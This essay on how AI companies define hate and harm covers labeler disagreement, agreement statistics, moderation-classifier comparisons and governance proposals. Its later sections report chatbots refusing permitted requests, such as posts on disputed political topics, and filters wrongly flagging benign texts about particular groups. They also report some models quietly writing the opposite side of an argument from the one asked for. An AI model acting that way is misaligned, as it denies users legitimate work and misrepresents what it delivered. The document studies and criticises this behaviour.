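*D3CODE* (2024), by Davani, Díaz and colleagues, collected judgments from more than 4,000 people in 21 countries on how offensive some 4,500 sentences were. The answers varied substantially by region, and part of the variation was associated with the participants' moral values, such as how much they cared about purity or authority. A company that hires all its labelers in one country is therefore making a decision about values, even if it chose the country for its low wages.

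More varied labelers may not be enough, because they can only choose among the answers a model offers them. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models. For example, if both answers to a request for a religious joke are polite refusals, labelers in any country can only judge how polite they are.

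Replacing human labelers with a language model introduces a different bias. According to *xList-Hate* (2026), a paper on hate speech detection, earlier comparisons found that human judgments reflect the labeler's background and group, while a model's biases reflect its training data and the aims its developers trained it for. Models also often disagree with each other about the same text.

### What an agreement score measures

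Researchers often summarize labelers' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, the share of pairs of labels on the same text that differ. Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, the share of pairs that would differ if labels were drawn from the whole collection regardless of text. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. Krippendorff advised relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.8.

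Suppose ten labelers, five of whom belong to a certain religion, judge three texts. All ten call a death threat harmful, and none of them call a soup recipe harmful. The third text is a joke about the religion's followers. Four of the five followers call it harmful, and none of the other labelers do.

Ten people form 45 pairs. On the joke, 24 pairs (53%) disagree, and on the other two texts none do, so the observed disagreement, Dₒ, averaged over the three texts, is 0.178. Of the 30 labels, 14 are "harmful" and 16 are "not harmful", so 224 of the 435 possible pairs of labels are mixed, and the expected disagreement, Dₑ, is 0.515. Alpha is 1 − 0.178/0.515, or about 0.65. Calculated separately, alpha is 0.74 for the believers and 1 for the others, so most of the disagreement is between the groups.

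Replacing the threat and the recipe with two more jokes that get the same votes as the existing jokes lowers alpha to −0.07, although no labeler has changed their mind. A dataset that mixes core and contested categories can therefore have a respectable alpha even when labelers do not agree at all about the contested part. A developer who wants to claim that people agree on what is hateful should report alpha for that category alone.

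### Counting the same ten people in different ways

The company still has to decide what to do about the joke. Suppose the labelers scored it from 0 (harmless) to 4 (extremely harmful), with 2 or more counting as "harmful", and the believers gave it 4, 4, 3, 3 and 1, while the others gave it 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0.

| Rule | Result | What happens to the joke |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 4 of 10 call it harmful | Allowed |
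| Average | 1.7 out of 4, or 0.425 on a scale from 0 to 1 | Blocked at a threshold of 0.4, allowed at 0.5 |
| Most affected group decides | 4 of 5 believers call it harmful | Blocked |

Unlike a majority vote, averaging counts how strongly people feel, as Feinberg's balancing test does. But it also lets labelers sway the result by exaggerating. If the one tolerant believer changed her score from 1 to 4 to help her friends, the average would rise from 0.425 to 0.5.

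Both rules also depend on whom the company hires. If believers are a tenth of the population, a representative panel would have one believer for every nine others. With the same average scores in each group, the joke's result falls from 0.425 to about 0.17. A panel that represents the public fairly would therefore give this minority almost no influence over how jokes about it are labeled.

Letting the most affected group decide avoids that problem, and it does not always lead to more blocking. Gay labelers may see nothing wrong with a gay comedian's use of a reclaimed slur that most other people would flag. But somebody has to choose the group, and a woman who left the religion after an unhappy childhood may also feel affected by the joke and want to tell it. Where most of the population and the courts support the religion, the rule gives more protection to people who are already well protected.

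A developer can also avoid settling on one label in advance. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that predicts how individual labelers would judge a text and lets the developer choose who sits on the jury. Practitioners asked to choose juries picked more diverse panels, which changed 14% of the classifier's decisions. They still had to decide who belonged on the jury, but they had to do it openly.

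### Moving the threshold

Suppose a classifier screens 1,000 requests, of which 100 are hateful under the company's rule. At a threshold of 0.7, it catches 70 of them and wrongly flags 18 acceptable ones. At 0.4, it catches 90 but wrongly flags 90. The lower threshold therefore stops 20 more hateful requests but wrongly refuses 72 more acceptable ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad each mistake is. Most people would accept such a tradeoff when the classifier screens for instructions on poisoning someone, but many would not when it screens jokes.

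The trade-off gets worse when hateful requests are rare. If only 10 in 1,000 requests are hateful and the classifier performs equally well, the lower threshold catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 99 others, so more than nine in ten of the requests it flags are not hateful.

These counts depend on the labelers' decisions about which requests are hateful. Blocking the religious joke counts as a wrongful flag if the company uses majority vote, but as a success if the believers decide. Two companies could therefore test the same classifier on the same jokes and honestly report different error rates.

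### How much of the disagreement is error

Some labelers are tired or careless, or have misunderstood the instructions, so a company should not treat every stray answer as a moral position. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022) provide the best evidence for this in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 tweets. The first group said whether they personally found each tweet hateful, and their agreement was about 0.20 on a statistic similar to alpha. The second group followed a detailed guideline, and their agreement was about 0.78. The third group had only a short definition and agreed no better than the first.

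An earlier study by Sap, Card and colleagues, *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), suggests that information can also correct labelers' mistakes. Labelers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told that its author was probably writing in African American English, apparently because some of them had mistaken the dialect for rudeness.

A detailed code can remove much of the disagreement among labelers, but a short definition may remove hardly any. Röttger's team distinguish a dataset that records what labelers believe from one that applies a single belief consistently, and they advise researchers to decide in advance which they want. They do not claim that a detailed code makes people agree about hate. A company enforcing its own rule has good reason to want the consistent kind of dataset, but it cannot then cite the labelers' agreement as evidence that people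 share its view of harm, because it told them which rule to apply.

### One sentence in seven systems

Companies make these choices separately, so their classifiers can treat the same words differently. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems, including OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation classifiers, Google's Perspective, and general-purpose models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. They built more than 1.3 million sentences from a template. Each hateful sentence combined "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, one of 55 hostile phrases and, in most cases, a call to exclude or hurt the group. Comparing sentences that differ only in the group named can show how much a score depends on the target.

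Hostile sentences about Christians scored 0.970 on average with Mistral's classifier, 0.814 with OpenAI's and 0.588 with Perspective. The same sentences about "woke people" scored 0.943 with Mistral's but only 0.417 with OpenAI's. Across all seven systems, sentences about sexual orientation, race and gender scored higher than sentences about education or special interests. Someone who shares Waldron's concern for vulnerable groups would want some difference of this kind, though anyone who thinks an insult is equally bad whoever receives it would call it bias.

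Scores from different systems are not directly comparable. Fasching and Lelkes inferred flagging thresholds of about 0.40 for OpenAI's classifier and about 0.629 for Mistral's, so only OpenAI's would flag a text that scored 0.5 on both. Perspective measures toxicity rather than hate and does not produce a yes-or-no decision. The gaps in scores may therefore look larger than the differences in what the systems would block.

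For "All [slur] are great people", with racial slurs against Black people, Claude's hate scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998, while those of OpenAI's classifier ranged from 0.018 to 0.142. Claude apparently treated the slur as hateful regardless of context, while OpenAI's classifier gave more weight to the positive wording around it. Mistral's classifier gave scores above 0.99 to positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan that contained no slur, and OpenAI's gave them 0.03. Praise for the Klan is harmful, but neither score follows from a dictionary definition of hate.

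Fasching and Lelkes gave the general-purpose models no definition because they wanted to see which one each model would apply. A company that supplied a detailed policy might get more consistent results. The study also has no human verdicts for comparison, so it can show that the systems' verdicts differ but not which are right. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, the two researchers are now comparing the systems' verdicts with people's judgments.

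### Wrongful flags on stories about people

In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025) looked only at text that a filter should allow. They ran about 568,000 texts through five moderation systems. Most of the texts were online comments that labelers had already judged, but some were plot summaries of films and television shows. The researchers treated a summary as acceptable if its film or show was rated suitable for 13- or 14-year-olds.

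For systems that give a yes-or-no answer, the researchers compared how often each system flagged acceptable texts about a group with how often it flagged acceptable texts overall. They divided the first rate by the second, so a ratio of 1 means the group fares no worse than average. On the newer material, mostly plot summaries, Claude with Anthropic's moderation instructions flagged about 8% of acceptable texts overall and 25% of those about men, a ratio of about 3. OpenAI's classifier flagged only 3% of acceptable texts overall, but its highest ratio was about 5, also for texts about men.

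Texts about non-Christian religions fared badly in every system, while those about straight people and Christians mostly did not. The reasons for the flags tended to follow familiar associations, linking disability with self-harm and non-Christian religions with hate. In a sample of 50 acceptable comments that OpenAI's classifier had flagged, 42 were about politics.

Age ratings are a sensible outside standard, since an adult should usually be allowed to write a story that a 13-year-old is allowed to watch. The older comments are a less independent standard, because earlier labelers decided which ones were acceptable. If those labelers were too quick to condemn a dialect, the study would count a filter that copied them as correct.

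Some of the wrongful flags are clearly errors that training can fix. OpenAI had trained its classifier partly on simple phrases with different identity words inserted. On a test that used similar phrases, its wrongful flags fell to almost nothing for seven of the nine groups but remained high for gay and straight people. Perspective, whose developers have worked on this problem for years, had the lowest worst-case ratio of the five systems, at 1.58.

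### What happens when users ask

A user can't predict from a classifier's score whether a chatbot will write what he wants. The Future of Free Speech tested five chatbots directly in early 2024 by giving each one 28 prompts, for a total of 140 requests. Ten of the prompts asked what arguments people make for a disputed position, and 18 asked for a Facebook post defending one side. The chatbots refused about 41% of the requests. They gave the arguments 94% of the time but wrote the posts only 39% of the time. Three of the five wrote a post saying COVID-19 had not leaked from a Chinese laboratory but refused to write one saying it had.

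OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged only one of the 28 prompts, but ChatGPT refused eight. Most of those refusals probably came from the chatbot's training rather than the classifier. The organization called its evidence anecdotal, which seems fair for 28 prompts that its own staff chose.

Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) ran a larger test for the same organization in August and September 2025, giving each of eight models 64 prompts, or 512 in all. On average, the models accepted about 83% of the prompts, and the table shows the share for each model.

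| Model | Arguments | Facebook posts | All prompts | Same company in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not tested |
| Llama 4 | 100% | 93% | 95% | Not tested |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
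| Qwen3-235B | 75% | 40% | 53% | Not tested |

All three companies in both tests improved, and Claude went from writing none of the posts to writing more than half. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the second test had more than twice as many prompts, and the added ones may have been easier. The researchers also sent each prompt only once, in English. The trend may not extend to other subjects, since the Oversight Board still found frequent refusals in 2026 when it asked for criticism of certain foreign leaders.

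Only the two Chinese models refused to summarize arguments, and every such refusal concerned a subject sensitive in China. The other models' refusals were all for Facebook posts. A company can defend that difference by arguing that a post is ready to publish, but a user who has the arguments can turn them into a post in a few minutes.

For *Measuring Free Expression in Generative AI Tools*, Greene and Shapiro (2025) sampled 50 news headlines instead of choosing topics by hand. They had models turn the headlines into 264 questions, then asked four models to argue both yes and no. None of the four refused a request, even when OpenAI's classifier had flagged the original headline as harassment. But when they were asked for a social media post arguing "no", GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote one arguing "yes" 22% of the time. For example, when asked to oppose public funding for broadcasters, DeepSeek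 called public broadcasting "a lifeline for education and culture".

GPT-4o classified which side each post took, matching human coders 89% of the time, so the rates of 2% or 3% for some other models could be classification errors. A rate of 22% is harder to explain that way. A test that counted only outright refusals would have given GPT-4o a perfect score. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues counted an answer that contradicted the request as a refusal, which is one reason their results and Greene and Shapiro's "no refusals" can both be correct.

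## Proposals for who should define harm

GPT-4o was at fault for writing a post for the wrong side of an argument only if someone had decided that it should argue for either side. Developers currently make that decision. Reformers would base some or all of it on international human rights law, or let the public or individual users make some or all of it. Developers could also keep the decision but stop classifying offense as harm.

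### The company decides and publishes its reasons

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution both work this way. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and dozens of employees have written parts of it. A group from several departments approves the final text. In February 2025 OpenAI put the Spec in the public domain, so other developers may copy or adapt it. The company also publishes test cases that show where its models depart from the text, which helps outsiders tell an intended refusal from a mistake.

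Anthropic's January 2026 constitution absolutely prohibits Claude from doing a few things, such as helping anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties. For nearly everything else, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh considerations such as how likely and severe a harm is, how many people it would affect, and whether they consented. Anthropic also asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that works best across all of them. For example, most people who request a joke about a religion probably want to laugh at it, and a few want to hurt a believer. Claude's response then depends on how many of each it expects and how it weighs amusement against hurt.

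Publishing the reasons for a rule lets critics challenge specific wording and makes it harder to change the rule unnoticed. OpenAI also says that its staff often reach agreement once they write down a tradeoff precisely. A company can correct a bad rule within weeks, while governments may need decades to amend a treaty.

Readers of a published rule have no vote on it. OpenAI says that public feedback has led to many changes since 2024, but OpenAI chose which feedback to act on. It also has its own interests. The Model Spec aims to empower users and developers, prevent serious harm, and maintain OpenAI's "license to operate". The last goal could justify refusing to write a harmless limerick that might anger a government able to block the service.

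Comparing the company to a magazine editor is a weaker defense when many developers have copied one another's prohibitions, because a dissatisfied user then gains little by switching.

### Human rights law decides

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty of 1966, protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds. A state may restrict this freedom only if the restriction passes three tests:

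- Legality: a published law states the restriction clearly enough for people to know what they may say.
- Legitimacy: the restriction protects the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals.
- Necessity: the restriction achieves its aim, no less intrusive measure would do so, and the cost to expression is in proportion to the benefit.

Article 20 adds a duty. States must prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. The Rabat Plan of Action, UN guidance from 2013, lists six factors for deciding whether such speech is serious enough to be a crime:

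- the social and political context;
- the speaker's status;
- the speaker's intent to incite an audience against a group;
- the content and form of the speech;
- how widely it spreads;
- how likely it is to cause harm, and how soon.

A man who reads a religious joke alone has no audience to incite. If a governor tells the same joke at a rally outside a mosque during a week of riots, several of the factors count heavily against him. Some of the factors resemble Feinberg's, but none depends on how offended anyone feels.

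The treaty does not bind companies, but under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights they should avoid infringing people's rights. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues therefore accept a detailed, published company policy in place of a law.

The best argument for this approach is that no single company or government wrote the standard. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) notes that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which preceded the treaty, had drafters from China, Chile, Lebanon, India and the Soviet Union as well as the Western powers. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the treaty, applies Article 19 to state restrictions on websites, blogs and search engines, as the Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions* notes. The committee has also addressed questions very close to those chatbots raise. In its view,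 blasphemy laws violate the treaty unless the speech amounts to incitement under Article 20, and it has expressed concern about laws against insulting monarchs.

Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues used the three tests to grade the published rules of eight companies. On hate speech, they asked whether each company named the groups it protected, the reason for the restriction, the type of speech it restricted, and any exempt users, such as journalists. Only Mistral AI gave a closed list of protected traits in its usage policy, but its terms of service had a different list that ended in "etc." xAI had no hate speech rule, and none of the other seven companies gave a clear reason for theirs. On disinformation, four companies offered at least a broad definition, but none explained what harm justified the whole restriction.

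They were more generous about necessity, passing Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI largely because the companies had reported efforts to refuse less often. Meta, for example, said that refusals on debated political and social topics had fallen from 7% in one model to below 2% in the next. This shows that Meta wants fewer refusals, but not that the remaining ones are necessary.

Calvet-Bademunt took the idea further in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, by turning legality, legitimacy and necessity into criteria that engineers can check when they draft a rule on misinformation or disinformation. He applied them to eight companies' policies as of January 21, 2026, and found vague prohibitions, poorly explained theories of harm and little discussion of less restrictive alternatives. Under these criteria, a company that wanted to refuse the vaccine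 post would have to name public health as its aim, explain how a misleading but accurate post threatens public health, and show why adding the missing comparison would not be enough.

The approach also counts the harm of leaving information out. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025) grades a risk by how severe it is, whom it affects, how likely it is and whether the harm can be remedied. Its case study concerns news articles about Donald Trump's false claim in 2024 that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. A model could fail readers by repeating the claim without correcting it, leaving it out, or denying it without evidence. A list of forbidden content would catch only the first of these failures.

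Even a precise rule may not make a chatbot predictable. *Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor et al., 2026) starts from the legal distinction between a rule, such as a speed limit of 50 miles per hour, and a standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed. With a rule, drivers know what is allowed, and most of the power stays with whoever drafted it. A standard gives more power to the police and the courts, who can take account of fog or an empty road.

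Facebook's hate speech policy became more rule-like over the years, at least until 2025. Yet Keydar and colleagues argue that the language models increasingly used to enforce it behave as if they were applying a standard. They call the result "rules by the millions" because a model in effect applies a vast number of tiny, context-specific rules that regulators can hardly inspect. Suppose a company forbids comparing a religion's followers to animals. Strictly applied, the rule blocks a vicar's joke comparing his congregation to sheep. A language model may well allow the joke, which is the better result, but users can then no longer rely on the published rule to predict what will be allowed.

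A rule that quotes human rights law can be just as uncertain. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists several rewordings of a rule about freedom of expression and religion. Under one, an answer violates the rule only if it directly restricts, prohibits or coerces people who exercise those rights. Another requires "respect for individual conscience, opinion, and religion". The religious joke satisfies the first version because it doesn't prevent anyone from practicing their religion, but it could easily violate the second.

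Governments can also exploit the treaty's list of aims. The Turkish court that blocked Grok's posts cited public order, which is on the list. Anzabi (2026), in *In Geneva, the World Can Anchor AI Governance in Free Expression*, replies that the proportionality requirement exists to constrain this kind of reasoning. The Human Rights Committee has similarly said that a restriction meant to protect morals cannot rest on a single tradition. These are good legal answers, but they do not protect a company if a court ignores them.

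There is also less international agreement on the law than the list of drafters suggests. The Soviet Union abstained when the UN voted on the declaration it had helped to draft, and China has signed the treaty but never ratified it. The United States ratified it with a reservation to Article 20, because the First Amendment protects some speech that the article requires states to prohibit. A company that adopts the Rabat factors is therefore closer to Waldron than to Baker on incitement. It can still reasonably argue that a treaty interpreted in decades of rulings is a better starting point than its own preferences.

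Su (2022) sees some use for human rights law in AI governance but advises tempered expectations, partly because companies may co-opt the law by citing it while changing little. Shany, one of Keydar's co-authors, finds few if any effective international efforts to adapt human rights law to AI. In a 2025 joint declaration published by the OSCE, a European security organization, free-expression officials from the UN and three regional bodies called for AI systems to comply fully with human rights law. But Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues admit that nobody is sure how standards written for public speech apply to a private chat. The Rabat factors, for example, were written for cases with a separate speaker and audience, but someone reading a chatbot's joke at home may be both.

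### The public decides

A third approach is to ask the people who use chatbots or live among others who do. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans went online to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals, which produced more than 1,100 statements and 38,000 votes. The researchers turned the best-supported statements into a constitution. About half of its ideas matched those in the constitution Anthropic's staff had written, but the public's version emphasized objectivity and accessibility more.

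They then trained one model on each text. The models performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them similarly helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social dimensions, including religion and disability. Public drafting therefore didn't make the model perform worse, although the experiment involved only one country.

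OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a more international survey. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 requests on which reasonable people might differ. A separate model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. OpenAI had already trained that model on data about human preferences, so part of the agreement may reflect its training rather than the text of the Model Spec. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

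OpenAI updated its guidelines on political content as a result, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). But OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary, reports that OpenAI did not adopt two changes that participants supported, which would have allowed erotica and political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI explains that participants judged individual answers and did not necessarily consider wider dangers, such as mass political persuasion. OpenAI is also less likely to accept public proposals about rules that rank higher in its hierarchy. The rule against hateful content is at the top, so the public has the least influence over one of the most disputed rules.

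Combining many people's wishes into one rule also loses some of them. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published about 15,000 criteria, many written by survey participants, for good answers to 986 requests. For each request, they made a short list of up to four highly rated criteria that did not conflict with one another.

In one request, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. The full list includes a clear moral objection and a neutral, non-scolding tone, but the short list includes neither. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short lists often reflect the biases of the participants' dominant perspectives. The criteria predicted which of two new answers an individual would prefer only a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They predicted the crowd's combined ranking with about 75%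 accuracy.

The serious worry about letting the public define harm is that majorities will forbid whatever offends them. In FIRE's *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators*, Jacob Mchangama reports a survey of 33 countries by The Future of Free Speech, which he directs. In every country, fewer than half of respondents supported letting AI generate content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag. The Human Rights Committee has criticized laws against both kinds of speech, so public opinion and human rights law seem to conflict.

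The result does not prove that majorities want a ban, since some people may be undecided. The survey also asked about AI content in general, and people might answer differently about a joke that one person reads alone. Americans seem torn. In a May 2025 FIRE poll, 47% put free speech in politics ahead of protection from deceptive content, and 41% put protection first. Yet 69% were at least moderately concerned that the government might use AI rules to silence criticism of elected officials.

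One way to protect minorities is to require support from different groups rather than a simple majority. Anthropic's experiment did this by grouping participants according to how they voted and multiplying the groups' levels of agreement together. Suppose one group has 80% of the participants and the other has 20%. A ban on religious jokes has the support of 90% of the large group and 30% of the small one, or 78% of all participants. A rule that allows the jokes only on request has the support of 70% of each group, and so 70% overall. The ban wins a simple count, but the milder rule wins under multiplication, with a score of 0.49 to the ban's 0.27.

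This helps only if the procedure identifies the minority that needs protection. Ex-believers who want to mock their upbringing may be too few to form their own group. Someone also has to decide which public votes. Australians and Thais might write quite different rules about the limerick, and a worldwide vote would impose one country's answer on the other.

### Users and developers choose their own settings

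When people disagree about jokes, a company can let them choose, and OpenAI's defaults already allow a good deal of this. OpenAI wants any change to its defaults on truthfulness and objectivity to be visible, so a user who wants a one-sided vaccine post has to ask for it explicitly. Developers can also set limits. A Catholic school could turn off jokes about saints in its chatbot, while a comedy site could leave them on. For users under 18, OpenAI adds further safeguards to its fixed rules. OpenAI has suggested that it might eventually offer several sets of defaults, each reflecting different values.

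The argument for settings rests on consent, which Feinberg also took into account and which helps make the private joke an easy case. Mchangama defends a broader version he calls "User Empowerment". In his view, harm lies in how people use a tool, so the law should punish fraud and harassment committed with AI but not stop models from discussing controversial subjects.

But a setting records only the user's consent. The mourning woman has not agreed to find his joke on her father's memorial page, and the people who read the vaccine post have not agreed to be misled. One answer is to leave these cases to the law and to the moderators of the site where he posts, who can see the page and the audience. That works fairly well for a single joke, although a moderator usually arrives after the woman has read it. It works badly for five hundred posts on a hundred sites, because no moderator sees them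 all. A fixed limit on producing abuse in bulk would help without stopping anyone from reading a joke at home.

Settings also leave the company to choose the defaults, which OpenAI itself calls "powerful", partly because many users will never change them. The company still needs a definition of harm to decide which limits no user can lift. But settings can reduce the number of questions on which everyone must accept the same answer.

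### Separate rules for harm and offense

An AI company could also keep harm and offense on separate lists. For each entry on the harm list, the company would say whose interests the content sets back, how it wrongs those people, and what evidence supports the claim. Its model would refuse requests for that content. For entries on the offense list, the model would use weaker measures, such as a warning, a setting that is off by default, or a sentence of context.

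Companies have partial precedents for this. The Rabat Plan separates criminal speech, speech that may justify civil or administrative measures, and lawful speech that raises concerns about tolerance and civility. OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec also had three levels, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. It prohibited sexual content involving minors altogether. The model could not supply dangerous information or sensitive personal data, but it could transform such material if the user provided it. It could produce erotica and gore in appropriate contexts.

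OpenAI now describes its hard rules as mostly concerned with catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, breaking the law and undermining the chain of command. They also include a rule against hateful content, although much of that content is legal in the United States and does no direct physical harm. If OpenAI listed harmful content separately from other content it refuses to help produce, it would have to say whether it considers hateful content harmful, as Waldron does.

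That openness is the main advantage. A person could accept the ban on helping poisoners without accepting the company's view of religious jokes. Evidence could also change the harm list. If good studies showed that people who privately generate hateful text go on to attack others, the company would have a reason to add such text.

The weaker measures would have to be mild. OpenAI gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and says an answer that begins by questioning the ethics of the business would violate the Model Spec. If a lecture is inappropriate there, even though tobacco kills people, it would be hard to justify one before every joke about a bishop.

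Waldron would object that separating the lists does not make this scheme neutral, because a company must still decide whether hateful speech is harm or offense. A company that lists it as offense rejects his argument about equal standing, and the people targeted by the speech may feel that the company is telling them their injury does not count. A company that lists it as harm rejects Dworkin's argument instead.

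A partial answer is to divide the category by what the user is doing rather than by subject. Threats against Anna, or a campaign to drive her off the neighborhood forum, belong on the harm list under almost any theory. Five hundred posts calling her compatriots vermin also belong there if Waldron is right about assurance, and a company could say that it has adopted his view. A bigot's monologue for a novel could go on the offense list. The polite claim that her compatriots are less intelligent by nature would remain in dispute, and since no definition of harm will settle how to classify it, the company would have to defend its choice by argument.

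### The joke, the vaccine post and the limerick

The table shows the most likely result for each request, assuming the man reads the religious joke alone and the user who wants a limerick about Thailand's king is in Australia.

| Who or what decides | Religious joke | Vaccine post | Limerick |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company, with published reasons | Varies by company; OpenAI's rule on hate covers contempt for believers, not mockery of a doctrine | No clear ban at OpenAI; forbidden by Anthropic's usage policy if misleading | Nothing in OpenAI's rule on local law justifies a refusal |
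| Human rights law | Allowed, because it incites nobody | Allowed with the comparison added; refused only if nothing milder would protect readers | Allowed |
| The public | Possibly refused, judging by the 33-country survey | Depends on the country and the wording of the question | Depends on whose public votes |
| Users and developers | Allowed if the user wants offensive humor | Settings cannot decide, because the post's readers have not consented | Allowed |
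| Separate rules for harm and offense | Allowed, perhaps after the user changes a setting | Treated as possible harm; comparison added, refused if the user intends to deceive | Allowed |

Public polling differs from most of the other approaches in how it treats the private joke. Human rights law, user settings and separate rules all allow it because their test is what the joke does to someone other than the man who requested it. People answering a poll about AI content that might offend believers may judge the joke itself. If the man says he wants to send it to his grieving neighbor to upset her, the difference largely disappears, since every approach could include a rule against harassment.

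The main question about the limerick is whose rules should apply in Australia. Under human rights law, the answer is the same in Brisbane and Bangkok, even though Thai courts do not follow that law. Under user settings or separate rules, the model could write the limerick in both cities, with a warning in Bangkok. A company might still refuse in Bangkok so that its service stays available, but that is a business and legal reason, and the company should not tell the user that the limerick is harmful.

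The approaches differ most over the vaccine post. Anthropic's rule requires the user to avoid misleading anyone, while human rights law requires the company to show that a milder measure would fail. Separate rules would also treat the post as a question of harm, but would have the model refuse it only if the user meant to deceive, which the model can seldom detect. In practice, both human rights law and separate rules would usually lead the model to write the post and openly add the missing comparison. The user can delete the comparison before publishing, which leaves only the site's moderators to protect readers.
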